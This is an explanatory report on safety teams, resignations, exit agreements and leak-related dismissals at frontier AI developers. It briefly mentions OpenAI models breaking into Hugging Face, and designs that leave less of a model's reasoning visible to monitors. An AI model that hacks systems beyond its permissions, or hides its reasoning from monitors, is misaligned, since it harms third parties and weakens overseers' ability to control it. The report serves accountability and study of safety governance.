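OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". He had left OpenAI by August.

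OpenAI's closure of its mission alignment team was probably less important to safety than the team's name suggests. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of a team that kept AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But according to Data Phoenix, OpenAI also called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. A seven-person team with that job is a poor comparison for Superalignment, which did technical research.

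The Preparedness team matters more, because it assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI announced it in 2023 and less than a year later moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning, according to *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness*. In December 2025 the company was searching for a head again, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the job was part of a larger Safety Systems group. Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026, after leaving Anthropic.

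In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, is leaving after two years in that post, and Saachi Jain has taken over on an interim basis.

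The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denies this, and a spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for the first version of the story and reported that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head of Preparedness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and Scandinaro now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.

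OpenAI and the newspaper agree that separate leaders handle separate risks and report to Jain, and that Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness. They disagree about whether this is still a team.

Splitting the work is defensible. The Next Web points out that warnings can pile up unread in a central risk office, and that specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch problems earlier. But a single team can compare risks across subjects, and regulators and staff know whom to hold responsible. In any case, Preparedness never made the final decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

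The framework survived the reorganisation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on the day of the denial, reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had already slowed the model's development. Whoever produced that evidence still had enough influence to affect the schedule.

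For someone with a concern, repeated reorganisation probably lowers d even when the work continues. OpenAI's safety systems group had three heads between 2024 and 2026. A researcher who had spent a year convincing one head that a test result was alarming would have to start again with the next, who might also be less sure of the job.

### Resignations over advertising, values and weapons

Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026, for largely different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He talked about studying poetry, and did not accuse Anthropic of any particular failure.

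Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, gave a much more specific reason for resigning in an essay for the New York Times. OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and Hitzig feared that a business reliant on advertising would learn to use this information to manipulate them. She did not object to advertising in itself, and she suggested other ways to fund the service. OpenAI could have met her objection by changing its product, but it is hard to say what Anthropic could have done to keep Sharma.

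Turner spent a long time raising objections before he resigned. He says he first objected to Google's sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had killed at least two people in January 2026. He broadened his campaign when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, with no exception for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied.

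Turner also tried to recruit Dean, who had more leverage. Dean had publicly opposed the uses that worried Turner, and he signed a court brief backing Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Over lunch, Turner tried to persuade him to threaten to leave. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, because if he had, Turner would expect the contract to contain some binding limits. Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 one night that Google had signed the contract, and he left on 9 June.

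This is one side's account, and neither Dean's nor Hassabis's private conversations are public. Dean left Google in August anyway, together with three senior colleagues, for a start-up. A threat to leave works only if the company hears it while it can still change course. If Turner was right about Dean's leverage, Google lost him without having to give up anything on weapons.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining rather than safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he joined Anthropic in about May 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry.

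He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood the risks and raced anyway. He insisted that the fear of extinction was sincere, and that executives often sounded calmer in the press than in private. He believed incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had made it more feasible for American developers to agree on a pace, and that avoiding a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

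Coxon was concerned about what would happen next, because people under pressure to race cut corners and skip steps in oversight. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He revealed no secret test and accused nobody of breaking a rule.

Coxon's sacrifice was easier to verify than his forecast. Anthropic requires six months' service before any shares vest, and he left after four, so he forfeited his entire grant. The size of the grant is not public. On the hypothetical $4 million grant that vests over 48 months, he would have received $500,000 in shares by staying two more months, and he could have issued the same warning then. He still owns equity in OpenAI, and his criticism could only lower its value. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years and presumably kept vested stock.

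Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that others had already said much the same thing as Coxon. Coxon's post still had more than 115 million views within about a day. He had forfeited shares, which made it hard to call his warning a marketing stunt, and the post came only weeks after the Hugging Face hack was disclosed. His colleagues' subsequent actions may have mattered as much.

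Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade above 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers have only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

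Hubinger's estimate is less unusual than it may sound. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, Nolan notes, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when the question concerned loss of control. But it was unusual for a serving head of alignment to say it while his company prepared to sell shares to the public. Hubinger and Marks accepted nearly all of Coxon's description of the danger and kept their jobs. They disagreed with him about how someone who believes that description should act, which the facts about the models do not settle.

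### The response in Congress

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, lists their proposals:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that humans could activate in any AI system.
- Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced legislation with the Democrat Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
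- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI.
- Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee with members from both parties.

The House's Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. With four working days left before the November elections, Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility.

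The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, a Reuters report, describes a broader reaction than earlier staff warnings had drawn, including from lawmakers who seldom took part in debates about AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack the day after Coxon's post. But several lawmakers had sent OpenAI similar requests in the preceding weeks, and six members of the House had proposed compulsory security audits in July. Coxon drew more attention to an effort already under way, and nobody can say how many of the letters and bills would have come without him. Anthropic said it would keep testing its models aggressively and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases.

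He had more effect on the New York City Council. On 5 October Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo testified at a hearing where representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also answered questions under oath. According to a CNBC report reprinted by Ya Libnan (2026), three of those companies agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. A city council cannot regulate frontier developers as Congress could, but the hearing made them answer a resigned employee's charges in public.

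### Where leavers go

No public dataset tracks safety staff separately. The best recent figures, from the British company Zeki Data, cover about 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

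These ratios depend heavily on hiring, so they don't measure loyalty alone. Suppose a tenth of a company's staff leave every year. If the company grows by 110 per cent, it hires 12 people for each leaver, and if its growth slows to 10 per cent, it hires two. The ratio falls exactly as DeepMind's did, even though staff are no more likely to leave.

Dividing the growth rate by one less than the ratio of hires to departures gives a rough departure rate. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152 per cent for Anthropic and 97 per cent for OpenAI, which implies annual departures equal to about 7 per cent of starting staff at Anthropic and about 21 per cent at OpenAI. These estimates are crude because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025. The venture capital firm SignalFire also found higher retention at Anthropic, estimating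 in 2025 that 80 per cent of its recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI.

Most researchers and engineers who leave DeepMind go to rivals. Over the 12 months to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Staff told Nolan that people left for reasons including cash-heavy offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and the lab's turn from open-ended science to Google's products.

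Counts based on LinkedIn and similar public profiles have several weaknesses, and most of them are worse for safety staff:

- People update their profiles late or not at all, and some hide a new employer until it announces itself.
- Many researchers have the title "member of technical staff" whatever they work on, so a profile may not show who belonged to a safety team.
- A profile does not distinguish a resignation from a dismissal, or give the reason for either.
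- Safety teams are small. In a team of 30, one wrongly dated departure changes the annual rate by more than three percentage points.
- Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so its figures would miss the departure of a team's leader.

For safety staff, the available evidence is individual cases. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, also went to Anthropic and then to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, where Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, had already gone. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. Miles Brundage, whose AGI Readiness team OpenAI dissolved when he left in 2024, founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Any such list overrepresents famous leavers and would miss a junior evaluator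 who moved quietly to a bank.

### Whether critics find work again

Leike is the clearest case of a public critic whom the industry hired again. He accused OpenAI of neglecting safety and was leading alignment research at Anthropic by the end of the month. He had criticized one company, and his criticism suited a competitor that uses its reputation for caution to recruit.

Coxon and Turner are a harder test, because Coxon condemned the whole industry and Turner named senior people at Google who, in his view, had failed to keep a promise. Neither had joined another developer when he last described his position in public, but both had left by choice. Coxon said he was finished with the industry, and Turner wrote that he was unemployed and that giving up the work had not been a hard decision.

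Showing that developers refuse to hire their critics would require knowing who applied, who received no reply and why. Companies do not publish rejections, a recruiter who passes over a known critic can always cite another reason, and critics who do not want to return do not apply. A researcher deciding whether to speak out must therefore guess at this part of L from a few famous cases, which are a poor guide for someone with an ordinary record and no rival company waiting to hire them.

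## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Contracts that researchers sign when they join or leave a company can restrict what they say for years after they leave. Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI also risked losing vested shares under their exit contracts. Departing employees would normally keep such shares regardless of what they said later.

### What each contract forbids

A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, whether or not it embarrasses the company. Staff usually sign one when they join, and it still applies after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when the critic relies only on public facts. In a general release, the signer gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened, such as an unfair dismissal. The release does not restrict speech, but companies often put it in the same document as clauses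 that do.

| What a former evaluator might say or do | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disparagement clause | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We had four days to test the new model for bioweapons risk, which was far too short." | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| "The published launch dates show that this company rushes its safety tests." | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| "The unreleased model is the best chemist I have ever worked with." | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it |
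| Sue the company for an unfair dismissal | Allows it, within limits on what the claim reveals | Depends on the wording | Forbids it |

In July 2024, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had "squeezed" its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date, according to a letter to OpenAI from Grassley (2024), a Republican senator. Outsiders could not have learned this from public information.

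Beth Barnes, who leads METR, an organisation that tests developers' models, thinks non-disclosure agreements discourage criticism more than non-disparagement clauses do. She signed OpenAI's exit agreement. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, she points out that a non-disclosure agreement already covers anything a critic saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public facts. She also lists informal ways companies can put pressure on critics, such as losing interest in a joint project or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues.

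### OpenAI's exit documents

On 17 May 2024, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company made departing employees promise never to criticise it. Vox published many of the documents five days later.

A leaver first received a letter that gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. The agreement itself went much further than a release:

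- It banned disparaging statements about OpenAI for life.
- It banned interference with the company's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors.
- It made the terms of the agreement secret, so a signer could not explain their own silence.
- It made anyone who broke these terms liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

OpenAI offered nothing new in exchange, since departing employees already owned the units. Barnes later received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable, but departing employees had little time to get such advice. In two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was doing things by the book.

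One employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), someone he spoke to who drafts such contracts thought people with equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but considered the seven-day deadline unacceptable.

OpenAI's power over the units came from the founding documents of the holding company that managed them, which Altman signed in April 2023. These documents let the company cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero at its discretion, and decide who could sell in a tender offer. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers. He would still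 have owned the units but might never have been able to sell them.

CNBC found two more ways in which former OpenAI staff were worse off, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity and current employees $10 million. OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value". Staff had to tell the tax authorities that new units had a fair market value of zero, and some feared that the company would use the same figure for buybacks. OpenAI said it had never done so.

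These powers increased how much an employee could lose by leaving. An employee who resigned after month 18 of the hypothetical $4 million grant would normally keep $1.5 million in vested shares, but under OpenAI's terms, refusing to sign put those shares at risk too. By month 36, the vested shares at risk would be worth $3 million. The employee could lose the full $4 million in either case, so vesting no longer made it safer to leave and speak out. The longest-serving employees, who probably knew the most, had the most to lose by refusing.

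If the leaver values the freedom to criticise OpenAI at $250,000, they should refuse to sign after 18 months only if they think the chance of losing the vested shares is below one in six, and after 36 months only if it is below one in twelve. OpenAI has always said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat could still lead leavers to sign if they thought OpenAI might carry it out.

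### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", and by his account Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, refusing a non-disparagement clause put about $2 million of his equity at risk.

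Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the money. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision. He still could not disclose confidential information, because he had signed a separate agreement when he joined, but he could criticise OpenAI using public facts. Unlike people who had signed the agreement he refused, he could also talk about what the company had asked of him.

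OpenAI eventually restored Kokotajlo's equity, according to Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented him and ten other OpenAI employees without charge. Kokotajlo could not have counted on this when he refused to sign, so his case is weak evidence of what other departing employees should have expected.

### Apology and release

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman apologised for the provision, which he said he had not known about.

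The documents that Vox published made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's papers, and other senior executives had signed the exit letter and the agreement. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Mowshowitz notes that the chief operating officer signed paperwork with the same terms as late as 29 April. The signatures show that executives approved the terms, but not that Altman had read them. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the terms got into the documents without his knowledge.

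On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. The company was releasing most of them from non-disparagement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

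Some former employees remained unsure whether they were free to speak. In some of its correspondence, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because intentions can change. Barnes received an email that released her from two clauses but not from the whole agreement, which required both sides to sign any change. Jeremy Schlatter, who left when OpenAI was still a non-profit, noticed that he was free to criticise the company but apparently not to reveal that he had once promised not to. He asked the human resources department for permission to reveal this and received it.

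The secrecy term had also misled outsiders. Suppose half of those who leave a company have serious criticisms, and half of those critics would speak if they could. An outsider who hears nothing from a particular leaver should estimate a one in three chance that this person is a critic. If a secret agreement silences every critic, the chance is one in two, but an outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will still estimate one in three.

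*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released from them. It proposed that former staff who were free to speak should say so, which would make the others' silence more informative. Some websites similarly post a "warrant canary", a statement that they have received no secret government order, and take it down if one arrives.

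Schlatter's case shows why the small number of public statements was poor evidence that few people had been released. Piper said that everyone she knew of who signed after 2019 had received the email, except those with mutual agreements, and that earlier signers could get a release by asking. Barnes said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable criticism, but she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that companies would trust her with confidential information.

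OpenAI's promises did not end its control over tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The statement did not rule out a lower cap on how much they could sell.

### A Right to Warn

Eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier developer to sign by name, and he said he had nothing to warn about at present. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

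The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including to the public, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
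4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, said it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and called this "obviously crazy". He argued that companies had tolerated years of public worrying about AI because safety staff did not leak, and that product staff would stop involving colleagues who might block a launch. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a release, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

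Achiam's objection overlooks the letter's condition that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, staff must use it first. But the signatories did not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee who has just lost an argument is a poor judge of both. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He suggested treating the possible penalties separately, since a company might reasonably dismiss someone who publishes its secrets but should not sue or blacklist a person who was sounding the alarm.

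No frontier developer is known to have adopted all four principles. OpenAI and Anthropic have met part of the first by dropping non-disparagement clauses from their standard paperwork, though both have kept existing mutual agreements. OpenAI announced its change before the letter appeared. Askell said in 2024 that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy. That meets part of the second principle, but the signatories also wanted a way to reach regulators and independent experts.

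### Anthropic's severance agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements led people to ask about Anthropic's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in 2024 that the company had by default included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He also said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity.

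Severance is money a company pays someone whose job has ended, usually in return for signing a release. An employee who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost that payment but kept any vested shares, whereas departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares.

McCandlish also said that signers were free to reveal the agreements, and regretted that some earlier ones had been "unclear on this point". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where McCandlish posted, called this a lie and wrote that the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden signers to mention the non-disparagement terms. In a follow-up, McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements, and said that anyone who had signed one could now say so. He did not explain why he had described explicit terms as unclear.

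Developers do not routinely publish their staff contracts, so the current terms are hard to check. Jacob Coxon criticised OpenAI while he still held its equity, as Mills reported, and after resigning from Google, Alex Turner described its internal deliberations. These cases are indirect evidence that some former employees can now criticise the company they left, but people with stricter contracts would be less likely to come forward.

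### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The Washington Post (2024) was the first to report their complaint, which relied mainly on Rule 21F-17. The rule prohibits impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. It covers even threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information about legal representation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*).

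Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

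The whistleblowers wanted fines even if OpenAI had already changed the contracts.

The SEC rule protects only reports of possible securities law violations, so it does not cover a report of a dangerous test result alone. But a company that tells investors its model passed every test, when staff know it did not, may be misleading them, and an employee could report that to the SEC even if their contract forbids it. Broader protection for safety warnings would need new legislation.

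Senator Grassley, whose office had obtained the whistleblowers' letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked for copies of the revised agreements and for the number of times since 2023 that employees had sought the company's permission to give information to federal authorities. He set a deadline of 15 August.

The complaint has no known public outcome. The SEC does not usually announce investigations or decisions not to act. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) describes a May 2026 case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker as the first under this rule since Paul Atkins became the agency's chair.

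*In re Foot Locker* (2026) shows how the SEC might view OpenAI's main defence, that it never carried out its threats. Foot Locker had asked departing staff to give up any whistleblower award. The SEC found a violation even though it knew of nobody the clause had deterred and no case in which the company had enforced it. Foot Locker had also started to drop the clause before the SEC contacted the company.

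Foot Locker's penalty of $148,000 for 148 agreements was far smaller than many companies had paid for similar breaches in earlier years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024. At Foot Locker's rate of $1,000 per agreement, OpenAI would pay $500,000 for 500 agreements, a third of what it paid an average employee in stock in 2025. A fine of that size would do little to deter a company that wanted departing employees to keep quiet.

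### Which clauses the case for secrecy supports

Companies have good reason to keep some things secret, because a rival that learned how a developer trains its models could copy the method without paying for the research. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, accepts this in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines trade secrets as information that could help another organisation replicate a system and take away the company's advantage. Confidential information is a much wider category that also includes internal discussions and safety systems of no competitive value. Concern about rivals therefore justifies a non-disclosure agreement that covers the training method, but not one that covers managers' decision to shorten a test.

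Security also justifies keeping details secret. An evaluator who published the prompts that made a model explain how to spread a pathogen would help people who wanted to spread one. Reporting only that the model failed the test is much less dangerous, although it could still encourage someone to look for the right prompts. The evaluator could give the details to a regulator without making them public.

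Candid discussion is harder to protect without concealing misconduct. Engineers may stop admitting doubts in meetings if they expect to be quoted in the press, and the company would then learn about fewer problems. This is a reason to keep private who said what, but a weaker reason to hide a broken public promise, because outsiders have few other ways to find out about it. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gives the example of a team with too little time to carry out the company's published safety framework.

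Barnes likes Paul Christiano's idea for revealing a broken promise without revealing much else. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given capability until a safeguard is ready, and employees could anonymously and publicly attach caveats or contradictions. Readers would learn that someone inside disputed the promise, but not how the model worked. The company would still need a way to deal with false or malicious comments.

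None of these reasons justifies a non-disparagement clause, because criticism based on public facts reveals no secret. The best defence of such a clause is that a dismissed employee may not fully know why they lost the job, and the company may be unable to correct their account without exposing private information about colleagues. That could justify a clause that covers only the dismissal and that the company pays for with money it doesn't already owe the employee, but not a lifetime ban on saying that the company's models are dangerous.

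The company may want to hide how much it paid a departing employee so that the next one does not demand the same amount. But if it also hides the agreement, the public may take the former employee's silence for approval.

Threatening to take vested equity is the hardest term to defend, even as a punishment for leaks. Hilton says that OpenAI's joining agreements once allowed it to take vested equity from anyone it dismissed for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality, and he credits the company with withdrawing this. A company can sue over a real leak, but it has to prove the breach and the damage in court. Under a forfeiture clause, the company itself decides whether a breach occurred, and the penalty depends on how many shares the employee owns. Someone with $3 million in vested shares could lose all of it for revealing a test schedule, while a new recruit who gave a rival a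 model's design might lose nothing.

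## Leak investigations and dismissals

A company can enforce secrecy among its current staff without a forfeiture clause. American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so a company that suspects a leak can question employees, ask to see their phones and fire them without proving anything in court. Colleagues often learn little more than that someone is gone, and they have to use that to estimate q, the chance that the company would retaliate against them too.

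The best-documented case at a frontier developer is OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026.

### The researchers and the Hugging Face inquiry

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all worked on AI safety for years, as they explain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which is addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak came from Anthropic. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping the models' written reasoning readable to monitors. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

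In the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, Ryan Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

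Meanwhile OpenAI had let METR investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs. People familiar with the inquiry told the Journal that its scope caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to prevent outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, and Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact.

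Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was still developing its policies for such investigations during this one. METR published its findings in late August.

### The leak and the phones

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but he too worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

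Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set those chats to auto-delete. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

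OpenAI appears to have suspected that one or more of the researchers leaked information to Greenblatt, and that Greenblatt passed it to The Information. All three researchers deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. OpenAI would need to establish only the leak to Greenblatt to justify a dismissal, since an employee who gives a model's design to an unapproved outsider breaks the usual confidentiality agreement whether or not it reaches the press. The company has not said publicly that it established either leak.

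Searching a worker's personal phone is severe but not necessarily unlawful. California limits employers' demands to see workers' personal accounts and messages, with an exception for material that an employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation.

### The reasons each researcher heard

OpenAI gave its reasons for the dismissals orally, so the public knows them only from the accounts of the people it dismissed. An OpenAI spokeswoman later commented on parts of those accounts.

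| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way and used unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him which messages were at fault | Nobody had approved the use of Signal, but it was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and kept senior people informed | As for Korbak |
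| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | The access itself was not the problem |

Wang says she had asked nearly a year earlier for her access to the executive's messages to be removed. Her inbox mixed those messages with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes and did not share the contents with anyone. If OpenAI did not object to the access itself, it must have objected to something she did with it, but it has not said what.

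On 8 October, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given no reason except the way he communicated with METR. In the later interview with the Journal, he and Balesni said that company leaders had also cited their disappearing messages. The two versions are compatible if "the way" meant Signal, since METR's contractor was on the other end of those chats. But readers of the first version would not have known that the company had objected to deleted messages, which many employers would take seriously during a leak investigation.

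Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That is plausible, because someone who steals a phone cannot read deleted messages. The setting is less suspicious if many other staff use it, but OpenAI has published no figure. The deletion also deprived both sides of possible evidence, since the messages might have proved a breach or cleared the researchers.

### The letter and the reply

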